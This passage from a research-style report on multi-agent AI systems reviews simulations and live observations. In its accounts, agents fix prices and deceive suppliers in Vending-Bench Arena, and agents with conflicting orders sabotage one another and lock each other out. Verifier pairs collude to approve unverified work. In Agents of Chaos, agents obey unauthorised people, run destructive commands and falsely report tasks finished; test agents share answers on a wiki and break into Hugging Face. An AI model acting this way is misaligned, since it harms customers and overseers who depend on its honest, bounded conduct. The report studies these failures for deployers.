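An obvious remedy for shared mistakes is to run the reviewer on another company's model. In the clearest evidence for this, Chen compared votes among three different models of similar accuracy with votes among three answers from the single best one. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the different models and 0.80 for the repeated answers. The mixed group was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average, and more accurate in all 60 splits of the data. On maths problems, its 2-point lead could have been due to chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the errors of committees of different models were independent enough for voting to work in practice.

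Those correlations give a rough idea of what the insurer would gain. If the assessor and the reviewer are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no decisions, and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong on a share of claims equal to

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9.

If both agents use the same model (ρ = 0.80), they would both be wrong on 8.2% of claims. With two different models (ρ = 0.42), the figure would be 4.8%, and with independent errors it would be 1%. Changing the reviewer's model would therefore be worthwhile, since it would remove about two-fifths of the joint mistakes, but there would still be nearly five times as many as with independent errors. These correlations come from benchmark questions and may differ for claims, so the insurer would need to measure its own.

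Mixing models can also make a group less accurate, because weaker models outvote a stronger one. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from the 15 models. On average, the majority vote scored lower than the group's best member, by 10 points on a hard benchmark and 2 on an easier mix. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. These comparisons are a little unfair to voting, because the researchers needed the correct answers to know which model was best. An insurer could identify its best model in the same way by testing each one on a few hundred settled claims.

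Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. The three most correlated pairs of judges on Kohli's panel each consisted of models from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel was worth 1.9 votes, down from 2.2, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items.

Another difficulty arises when agents can see who is speaking. Soffer and colleagues labelled each peer as a member of the model's own group or another one, with groups defined by model family, by whether the peer was human or AI, or by an arbitrary colour. When a majority from its own group gave a wrong answer, the model adopted it in 16.7% of trials. The rate rose to 21.4% when one peer from the other group gave the correct answer. This effect disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. The insurer could also hide which model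 wrote each opinion.

Delegation complicates the choice further because a new combination of models may behave worse than a team made up of either model alone, as the mixed team of Sol and Nano did in *MasDrift*. The insurer would therefore have to test the combination as a whole.

Changing the model also doesn't protect against a false entry in the claims file, because the new reviewer would read the same entry. To catch it, the reviewer would need the policy and the customer's original documents as well as the assessor's notes.

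## Simulated markets, workplaces and societies of agents

The experiments on delegation and shared models mostly gave agents a single question or a short task. In a simulation, agents interact for hours, or for a simulated year, so a price agreement or a quarrel has time to develop. Researchers can also run tests that no company would try on its customers, such as giving three agents contradictory orders, and repeat them with another model. However, researchers have to invent the agents' environment, and the same agents may behave differently in a real one.

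### How researchers build a simulation

A simulation consists of agents with roles and goals, a record of the state of their world, and a mechanism that works out what each action changes. In a pricing game, a few lines of code can award each sale to the cheapest seller. When agents can propose anything in ordinary prose, researchers often use another language model as the mechanism. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta and Kumaraguru, 2026) simulated whole governments this way, with a "game master" that passed messages between ministries, determined what happened as a result and updated the state of the world.

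To measure what interaction adds, researchers need a baseline. In a decision task, they can give one agent all the facts the group holds. In a search task, they can run the same agents separately and compare how much they find per unit of computing with what the group finds. In a market, they can compare prices with those expected under competition, or an agent's profit with what it earns without rivals. If one agent with the whole file settled 95% of the insurer's test claims correctly and the team of four settled 88%, dividing the work would have lowered accuracy by seven percentage points.

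The government simulations had no such baseline. They compared ways of arranging agents, so they can't show how often a single agent would have broken the same rules.

### Sellers that match prices

Anthropic ran a pricing game based on Joseph Bertrand's model of competition, in which customers buy from the cheapest seller. Three to eight agents sold goods bought at the same wholesale price of 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. If everyone charges 15, a seller can win all the customers by charging 14.99, and a rival can answer with 14.98. Competition should therefore push the price down almost to 10.

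When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began to coordinate almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

Economists have a standard explanation of how sellers can keep prices high without an agreement. Suppose *n* sellers share the customers equally and make a profit of *m* per round between them. Each earns *m*/*n*. A seller that undercuts the others earns almost *m* once, but if they respond by cutting their prices to cost, it earns nothing afterwards. Over *T* rounds, holding the price is better if

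*T* × *m*/*n* > *m*, or *T* > *n*.

Three sellers therefore need to expect more than three further rounds, and eight sellers need to expect more than eight. A public board makes the threat of retaliation credible, because everyone sees a price cut at once.

Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because competition also produces identical prices when no seller can charge more than its rivals for the same product. Identical prices would be competitive at 10.01 but not at 15. Anthropic calls the silent matching collusion, but its post does not give the price those agents settled on.

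The insurer could face this problem when it buys repairs. If it asks three repair firms' agents for quotes on a portal where each can see the others' prices, it may pay too much even though the agents never exchange a message. Hiding the quotes from the other agents would remove the signal they use to match prices.

Similar behaviour can also hurt the agents. Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do well by cooperating but each is tempted to betray the other. The agents could communicate, and all adopted the same strategy. They then betrayed one another at the same moment, and their total reward collapsed.

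### Vending-Bench Arena

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) began as a test of one agent, which ran a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Results varied widely between runs, and every model had some runs that went wrong, for instance because it misread a delivery schedule. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, run by the testing company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. The averages are still uncertain, and the leaderboard has Claude Opus 5 at $11,182, give or take $2,094.

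In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each agent individually, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer. Competition cuts profits by different amounts for different models. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 alone and $10,530 in the Arena, and Grok 4.7 fell from $10,537 to $7,930. Claude Opus 5.5 fell 12%, from $9,235 to $8,094, which moved it from last place to second. Its lead over Grok is only $164 and comes from four games, so the change in ranking may be due to chance.

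The agents' conduct has attracted more attention than their profits. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel, and Andon Labs has since tested several newer models.

| Reported in 2026 | Models competing | Price coordination |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 and rivals | Opus 4.6 formed a cartel |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models |
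| June | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 joined, GPT-5.5 never did |
| July | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | All three agreed on a minimum price and Sol broke it |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None, but all three deceived suppliers |

The July case follows Bertrand's logic closely. The agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. Sol gave up one cent a bottle for a chance to take most of its rivals' customers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) adds that the agents wrote to each other under pseudonyms.

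The change from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 is the best-documented link between training and conduct in the Arena. Anthropic confirms in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 that it dropped the training that had contributed to Opus 4.7's dishonesty. Andon Labs then found no deception by Opus 4.8 and no attempt to gain control over a rival.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still joined price cartels and often threatened other sellers with a price war if they left. In one run, it raised the price of its main drinks by about 34% after an agreement. Anderson's summary, that the bad behaviour disappeared, is therefore slightly overstated.

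Removing the training also made the model easier to cheat and less profitable. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 and accepted prices roughly twice as high in negotiation. Its average balance in the single-agent test was $2,992 at the highest reasoning setting, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. An insurer would want its agents to be honest with customers and hard to cheat, and at least in this case, the same training affected both.

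Fable 5, which Anthropic released soon afterwards, moved back towards the earlier behaviour. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 started all the cartels in five Arena runs. In separate business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to form cartels, but the share of its emails that proposed coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

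### Teams that search and build together

Interaction can also improve results. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, other agents searched assigned parts of the code independently.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (about 9.9 per million), while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about 3.2 per million). But roughly half of the team's finds were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. Counting only flaws in those directories, the team found around 5 per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable.

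Much of the team's advantage therefore came from its freedom to choose where to search. The agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which a fixed assignment would have made harder. The team still missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. The choice of model also mattered, since a team of Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws.

In that search, an agent that misses a flaw doesn't damage the other agents' work. Building software is harder to divide among agents because the parts depend on each other. Anthropic asked teams of up to 80 agents to make a fantasy game in 12 hours, and measured how many of their proposed changes reached the shared codebase. Teams of 80 agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively, but most conflicted with other changes or were left unfinished.

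Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while also sharing files extensively. A company that tracked only the merge rate would have concluded that all three newer models had learned to cooperate. All the games were bad, because they did not run at a playable speed and their screens were hard to understand.

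### Facts that a group fails to pool

Psychologists use "hidden profile" tasks to study groups whose members each know something the others don't. Suppose four agents choose between two repair firms. All four know three points in favour of the first firm. Four equally important points favour the second, but each agent knows only one, and no two know the same one. Each agent therefore knows three points for the first firm and one for the second, and prefers the first, although the full list favours the second by four to three. The group will choose correctly only if its members mention what they alone know and the others give it proper weight.

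Anthropic ran 400 such episodes per model, with decisions about hiring, investment and property. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. In groups of four, most models chose the better option in 17% to 36% of episodes, while Mythos 5 did so in about 85%. A single coin toss for the whole group would have been right 50% of the time. If each agent had tossed its own coin, at least three of the four would have picked the better option 31% of the time (5 in 16).

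Someone who gave one agent the full file would correctly conclude that the weaker models could make these decisions almost perfectly, but would learn little about how four of them would decide together. The insurer could meet the same problem if its agents voted on a doubtful claim after each had read different documents. Asking each agent to list what it knows before any of them states a preference should help, though Anthropic did not test that.

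Trusting other agents more would not fully solve the problem, because some of their reports may be false. In another experiment, Anthropic had an agent choose between options it could not observe directly, such as two routes. Four scripted scouts sent it partly overlapping reports, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could infer this when one scout contradicted the others. As the scout lied more often, accuracy on the route task fell to 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5.

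Anthropic points out that these tasks reward opposite tendencies. A listener that doubts everyone will catch the liar but ignore the one colleague who knows something decisive. Mythos 5 did best on both, so it must have been better at judging which reports to believe, at least in these settings, rather than just more trusting or more suspicious overall.

### Agents with incompatible instructions

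Anthropic based another experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of one model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic let them work for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

The agents soon treated each other's changes as deliberate obstruction, whichever model they ran on. They sabotaged each other's work, disguised their own and tried to cut off each other's access. Tests of a single agent with the same instruction would not have revealed this behaviour, because it would have had no other agents to fight.

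The conflict ended in a truce in 98% of Mythos 5 runs, meaning all three agents agreed to stop or to settle the matter another way. Agents that reached a truce often apologised, removed the harmful changes and asked for a human to decide. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. In some runs, all but one of the agents gave up.

A count of final outcomes omits what happened earlier in each run. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force and later restored the others' access. If the insurer's payment agent were locked out for an hour, customers would wait for their money even if the agents later resolved their conflict. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and can act forcefully sooner.

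Some truces were also doubtful from the users' point of view. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to compete to write the fastest program and keep the winner's language. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losing agents then abandoned what their users had asked for, though no user had approved the agreement.

Agents come into conflict only when their goals are incompatible, but they can also cooperate too readily. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that had to verify each other's work under a rule they could not satisfy, with a reward that favoured approval. Once a pair had begun approving unverified work, Cahyono saved its history and restarted the pair from there under changed conditions. Pairs continued to approve unverified work even when told that the reward had stopped.

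Replacing one agent ended the collusion, but the remaining agent still approved unverified work. If the reward remained, the replacement eventually did so too, even when it ran on a different model. Erasing all of the agents' memory ended the collusion in every case, but erasing only part of it often did not. Repairing the channel so that the agents could do the checks properly also ended the collusion, and they then rejected faulty work as reliably as new agents did.

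The insurer's assessor and reviewer agents might develop this habit if the reviewer cannot open the policy documents and the insurer scores it on speed. Engineers who test the agents each morning with an empty memory would not see it. Changing the reviewer's model might not fix it, but giving the reviewer access to the documents probably would.

### Conventions and simulated governments

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how a population of agents settles on a shared convention. They repeatedly paired agents at random and asked each to choose a name from a list. A pair scored if both agents chose the same name. Each agent had a record of only its own recent rounds and was not told that it belonged to a larger group. Populations of 24 agents, and larger ones of up to 200, still settled on a single name without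 central coordination.

Some populations strongly favoured one name even though agents with no history showed no preference for it. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose 24 agents are evenly divided between names A and B. Whenever two agents disagree, one adopts the other's name, and A wins 55% of the time. The probability that the whole population ends up with A is

1 / (1 + (0.45/0.55)¹²) ≈ 0.92.

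With 200 agents, it is practically certain. A slight asymmetry in how agents react to disagreement therefore almost determines the group's outcome. Asking single agents which name they prefer would not reveal the asymmetry, and a test of their reactions would need several hundred trials to tell 55% from 50%.

Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a different name. A large enough minority of them could overturn an established convention, and how large depended on the model and the names. The experiments used Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. The choice of name also had no consequences beyond the score.

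Vedanta and Kumaraguru simulated governments of 21 to 28 agents, in roles such as the treasury, the central bank and the courts. Their three templates, labelled communist, socialist and US federal, divided power differently and are not meant to describe real countries. Another language model searched the transcripts for bribery, falsified records and other abuses of power. A run counted as a governance failure if at least one passage met the threshold. The table gives the share of runs that failed for three of the six models.

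| Model | Communist | Socialist | US federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that structure affected the results more than the choice of model did. They exclude models that failed almost everywhere from this claim, but leaving out the models on which structure had no effect makes structure look more important. Each figure also comes from only 8 to 12 runs, so one failure in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. Even so, the gap between 10% and 80% for Sonnet 4.5 is too wide to attribute to chance.

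The cause of the gap is harder to identify because the templates differ in several ways at once, including the number of agents, their roles, the economic rules and the wording. GPT-5 mini still broke rules when the researchers removed the political labels, so the labels alone do not explain its failures. The scoring rule could contribute, because a longer transcript has more passages that could qualify. If each passage has a 0.5% chance of qualifying, a run with 100 passages fails 39% of the time and a run with 200 fails 63% of the time. Vedanta and Kumaraguru acknowledge that the amount of text varied between conditions.

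The judge was reasonably accurate. On 200 passages that people also rated, the majority of human raters agreed with 82% of its accusations, and it found 74% of the passages that they considered corrupt. The study's percentages do not apply to claims handling, but the study gives an insurer a reason to test the arrangement of agents it will actually use, because two arrangements of the same agents may behave very differently.

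### How far simulated behaviour carries over

Most of Anthropic's simulations used copies of a single Claude model. Such copies behave alike, as the duplicate branch names and the flooded job queue showed, so these simulations may overstate how quickly the more varied sellers in an open market would coordinate. Identical agents are realistic for the insurer, because its four agents all run on one model.

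The incentives are less realistic. An agent in the Arena has one goal, which is to increase its bank balance, and there are no real customers who could suffer or regulators who could object. In one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether coordinating prices was collusion, noted that the simulation allowed sellers to exchange messages, and went ahead. A company that told its pricing agent to obey competition law might see much less price coordination, but it would have to test whether the instruction worked.

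Models also often recognise a simulation. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to rate how artificial various transcripts looked, the model easily separated fully simulated sessions from real ones. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model could tell real deployment data from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy. Recognising a simulation can change conduct for better or worse. Andon Labs saw Fable 5 consider withholding a refund because the customers were only part of the simulation, and saw Opus 4.8 decline to collude because collusion was probably against the rules. However, Anthropic found only modest changes in behaviour when it suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test.

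Simulated customers can be more forgiving than real ones. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents run actual businesses with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average loss of $89 and no sales, while the slightly older GPT-6 Astra had turned $500 into more than $15,000 in the vending simulation. The results are weak evidence about the models' ability, because three days is too short to judge a business and the tasks differ, but they do show that making a profit in a simulation is poor evidence that an agent would make one in a real business.

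Results can depend on settings that seem unimportant. Opus 4.8 made $5,787 in Vending-Bench at the "High" reasoning setting, nearly double its balance at "Max". Andon Labs suspects that the software had to condense the model's memory more often at "Max" because long reasoning filled its context. By contrast, Anthropic tried giving agents prescribed roles and then a chief executive in the game-building experiment, and neither made much difference. Researchers can find out which results are fragile only by varying the prompts and settings, and few simulations include many such variations.

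Words such as "collude", "lie" and "corruption" are also a problem because they imply intention. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes findings that even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices, and nobody would say those algorithms had a plan. Customers pay the higher price whether or not it was intended. A test report is easier to check if it states what the agents did, for example that they held prices 40% above cost for 20 rounds after exchanging a proposal and an acceptance.

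Human terms such as "collusion" are still useful where the agents' own text supports them. Fable 5 wrote that a proposal was "technically collusion" and then made the proposal. That is better evidence of collusion than matching prices alone, although a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what produced its behaviour. Engineers can also search the trace for such statements, which they could not do with an algorithm that only adjusts numbers.

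### What newer models do to an old test report

Several of these findings changed within months. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 left most of their shared code unmerged and rarely resolved conflicting orders, but their successors did much better on both. Mythos 5 pooled private facts in a task that other Claude models mostly failed. A company relying on a report about the older models would underestimate the newer ones and might forbid a team of agents that now works well.

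The Arena shows the opposite error. A May 2026 report on Opus 4.8 would have correctly recorded no deception, but a company that moved to Fable 5 in June would have been wrong to rely on it. Cartels in the Arena became less common, then more common again, and then there were none in September, when the models deceived suppliers instead. The insurer therefore cannot tell from a higher version number whether its old report is now too harsh or too lenient.

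A good simulation is still partly useful after its results go out of date, because the insurer can run the same scenarios on the new model and compare. But the old scoring may not suit the new model. For example, the insurer might have written a test that agents with conflicting orders fail if one locks out another. Mythos 5 agents that hold a contest and accept the result would pass, even though two of the three users would not get the work they asked for.

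## Observation of agents in live environments

A simulation contains only what its designers thought to include. Researchers can avoid this limit by observing agents that use real tools, keep their memories from one day to the next, and interact with people and other agents whom nobody selected. But the researchers lose much of their control over events, and sometimes they can't tell whether an agent or a person wrote a message.

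### Six agents and twenty researchers

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, in *Agents of Chaos*, set up six agents with email accounts, chat, files and persistent memory. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools and messaging. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, where it could run commands freely and rewrite its own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers gave the agents ordinary requests or tried to make them misbehave.

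The researchers describe eleven main case studies and count at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and accepted false identities. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not.

In one case, a researcher asked another person's agent to keep a password secret, and then to delete the email about it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After the researcher twice approved a drastic alternative, the agent reset its email account. It lost access to its mail and did not reliably check that the secret was gone. The insurer's intake agent could make a similar mistake if a customer asked it to remove a document from the claims file.

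That failure, like many others in the study, needed only one agent. But in another case, agents fell into a loop that lasted nine days. Shapira and colleagues had already seen a simpler loop, in which one agent kept answering the same emails because its instructions did not say when to stop. They eventually told it to answer only unread mail. That rule would not stop a loop between two agents, because every reply arrives as a new unread message. A short test might catch the start of such an exchange, but it would not show that the exchange would run for more than a week.

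Agents also passed unsafe practices and a defamatory claim to one another. But communication could also help, such as when agents coordinated in response to a suspicious request to see their configuration files. This was one of five cases in which agents behaved well under pressure. In the others, they recognised policy violations in a message sent to all of them, refused to help forge an email's sender, declined to tamper with data and resisted a manipulative person.

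A single failure proves that failure is possible, but an agent that refuses a request once may still comply next time. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate failure rates, and they did not follow OpenClaw's own security advice to keep untrusted people away from an agent's chat channels. People also started most of the agents' actions. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often agents would fail in a well-secured company.

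### A mailing list that never existed

In the AI Village, a public experiment that the organisation AI Digest runs, each agent has its own computer and writes its own memory, and all of them share a group chat that visitors can join. In May 2025, the agents set out to write a story called "Resonance" and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The four agents in this case were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* gives this account:

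1. o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people.
2. o3 told Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".
3. All four agents began trying to recover the missing contacts. Several people told them repeatedly that the list had never existed, but they kept searching.
4. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and their helpdesk. Sonnet did much the same and added three venues.
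5. After four days, the agents accepted that there had never been a list.

The agents ran for two hours a day, so each spent up to eight hours on the search. The event still took place, and 23 people came.

o3 had a habit that may explain the first step. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that it often made up placeholder details, such as a username, and later treated them as real. The likely reason is that the agents' software condenses their memories, and the fact that a detail was invented can disappear in the process. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the same process across several agents. During a session, an agent can check a doubtful claim against its log of actions, but after enough summaries only the conclusion survives, and the next agent accepts it.

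Sonnet's empty file probably made the problem worse, because an agent searching for the list could now find a file with the right name. A correction in the chat had to outweigh that file and the notes in several agents' memories. Using models from three companies did not prevent the error.

The details of the case are less certain than its outline. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a day-by-day account summarised by a Claude model, places the list before the agents chose a park for the event, while the recap places it afterwards. Nobody ran o3 alone on the same goal, so we don't know how long it would have searched without the other agents.

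### How much of Moltbook is human

Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit where only agents are supposed to post, opened in late January 2026. Within days, agents seemed to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion based on crustaceans and publishing manifestos against humanity. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, but the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them, or 88 agents per person. An unsecured database also let people post as any agent.

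Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use the timing of posts to separate human from autonomous activity. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. A person who prompts an agent at arbitrary times makes the timing irregular. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the mean gap. Gaps of 4, 4 and 4 hours give a score of 0, and gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours give one above 1.

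However, an agent can wake on schedule and find nothing worth posting. If it posts with probability *p* each time it wakes, its score is

√(1 − *p*).

Such an agent scores below 0.5 only if it posts more than three-quarters of the times it wakes. The last column of the table applies this reasoning to Li's three groups.

| Score | Li's interpretation | Share of accounts | How an agent that nobody prompts could get this score |
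|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% | It posts nearly every time it wakes |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% | It often wakes without posting |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% | It posts in bursts, or its computer is sometimes off |

The 15.3% therefore probably underestimates the share of autonomous accounts, and the 54.8% may include agents with unreliable hosting. Li also had no accounts known to be autonomous or human-prompted to check the method against. 82% of authors had posted too little to classify.

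Li's main check used a shutdown in early February, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. The results are hard to interpret because Li gives conflicting accounts of which agents returned first. Li concludes that human-prompted agents did, because 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. Elsewhere, Li attributes a rise in regular posting over the first three days to scheduled agents returning first.

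None of the six famous phenomena that Li traced, including the religion and the manifestos, began with a clearly autonomous account. This is weak evidence that humans started them, because only four of the first posters could be classified by timing. If those four were a random draw from the classified accounts, there would be about a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that none looked autonomous. Human prompting is a plausible source of the manifestos, but the timing data does not establish it.

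The evidence of automated spam is much firmer. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's original sample, almost all of them on one day. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) followed the site until 6 October and found that the 0.8% of posts flooded with spam held about half of all the comments it had stored. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people bypassed the site's checks to run spam campaigns and to plant instructions for agents in posts.

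De Marzo, Marin and Garcia are surely right that people could not have directed so many interactions one by one, but high volume doesn't prove that language-model agents were acting on their own. A simple script can post at any volume, and the four accounts in Li's sample wrote more than 131,000 comments between them.

### What Moltbook's agents do together

After removing the flooded posts, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that Moltbook showed many of the patterns seen on human sites. A few posts attracted most of the discussion, and a ten-hour-old post received new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. But a discussion with ten times as many comments got only about six times as many upvotes (10^0.79 ≈ 6.2), compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. In discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies typically had only three steps, however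 many comments there were.

Studies disagree about whether the agents influenced one another. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found "interaction without influence". Agents hardly changed what they wrote in response to votes or to the agents they talked to, and no lasting leaders appeared. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, a 2026 study of Moltbook, likewise found little evidence that moods spread from one day to the next. By contrast, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, tracked 148,000 agents over the first month and concluded that the agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of each community and enforced them.

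These findings may be compatible. An agent could adopt a community's usual format while continuing to write about the topics set in its owner's configuration files. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether the site is a thin imitation of human conversation or a form of social behaviour that looks quite different from ours.

Moltbook is a poor guide to the insurer's system. Most of its agents had no shared task, so little depended on whether they believed one another. In the AI Village, the contact list mattered to a goal all four agents shared, and a false claim about the list spread easily.

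### Agents that met on a wiki

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a series of timed questions about public statistics, in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) that each lasted only an hour or two. The agents found that they could edit a small German wiki from inside the sandboxes. Nobody had built it for them, but they used it to leave questions and answers for others taking the same test. Agents from the same testing infrastructure later broke into Hugging Face.

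De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed the edits made to the test pages under 1,201 usernames. The record is unusually useful because it preserves what each agent could have seen before it wrote. A page that took up a fifth of the list of recent edits attracted about a fifth of the newcomers. If two in ten recent usernames contained "Scout", about two in ten new ones did too.

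Wording followed a similar rule. Suppose a share *s* of the examples on a page use form A and the rest use form B. The probability that the next agent writes A is

*a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *s*,

where *a* is the chance of writing A when every example uses B, and *b* is the chance of writing B when every example uses A. For instance, some agents called the fourth question "R4" and others called it "#4". If *a* is 5%, *b* is 4% and 60% of the examples say "R4", the next agent writes "R4" with probability 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.6 ≈ 60%. Each page therefore tended to become consistent, while different pages kept different habits.

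A simulation reproduced the crowding on popular pages using agents that only picked from recent edits or sometimes started a new page. In it, 8.4% of pages attracted at least ten agents, compared with 9.7% on the real wiki. No agent had to lead the others or judge which page was best. The uneven attention on Moltbook is likewise weak evidence of a rich social life, because a very simple rule can produce a similar pattern.

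Copying may not have been the only cause of the match. The wiki did not log what agents read, and agents that received the same task at the same time may have written similar text for that reason. Terms coined on the wiki are better evidence of copying, because agents rarely used one unless it was already on the page.

The first few entries in the insurer's claims file could set a habit in the same way. If they read "approved" instead of "approved, subject to survey", later agents may copy the short form, and the payment agent may stop waiting for surveys. Engineers would probably miss this if they filled the test file with their own tidy examples.

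### What live observation adds and what it lacks

Some failures take many steps to develop. In another AI Village project, agents emailed charities to promote a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. Heifer International turned it down in separate replies to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. The claim grew over tens of emails until Opus wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally, even though Opus's memory recorded the rejection. An experiment that ended after the first email would have missed nearly all of this.

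Much of the exaggeration was probably a habit of the individual agents, although it looks like a clear case of a false claim growing as agents pass it around. The AI Village team also describes a batch of emails promoting a puzzle game, in which most of the Claude agents were inventing users or testimonials within about five to ten emails, even though no false report from another agent had prompted this. To find out how much Sonnet's report added, researchers would have to run the same agents with and without it, which they can seldom do in a live environment.

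Observers also often don't know how many times a failure could have happened, so they can't calculate a failure rate. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that after the wiki became public, volunteers kept finding other sites where agents had gathered. Nobody knows how many such sites there are, or how many agents took the same test without leaving a message anywhere. By contrast, an insurer that finds three double payments in a month can divide by the number of claims it settled, though it will still miss any double payment that no customer or auditor noticed.

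Live events are also hard to repeat. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* records that in 2026 the AI Village gave four newer models the goal of organising another event in San Francisco. The models, the visitors and the contents of the agents' memories had all changed since the 2025 project, so this was not a rerun. Shapira and colleagues could not keep their configuration constant for even two weeks, because the agents could edit their own instructions and OpenClaw was upgraded partway through, which fixed scheduled tasks that had often failed to run.

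The insurer could recover some of this control by saving a copy of the claims file and the agents' memories every night. If something went wrong on Thursday, engineers could restart the agents from Wednesday's copy and change one thing at a time, much as Cahyono did with pairs of colluding agents. They could replay the customers, the bank and the customers' own assistants only by feeding in their old replies, which might not fit what the agents now said.

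### Whether striking cases are selected for telling

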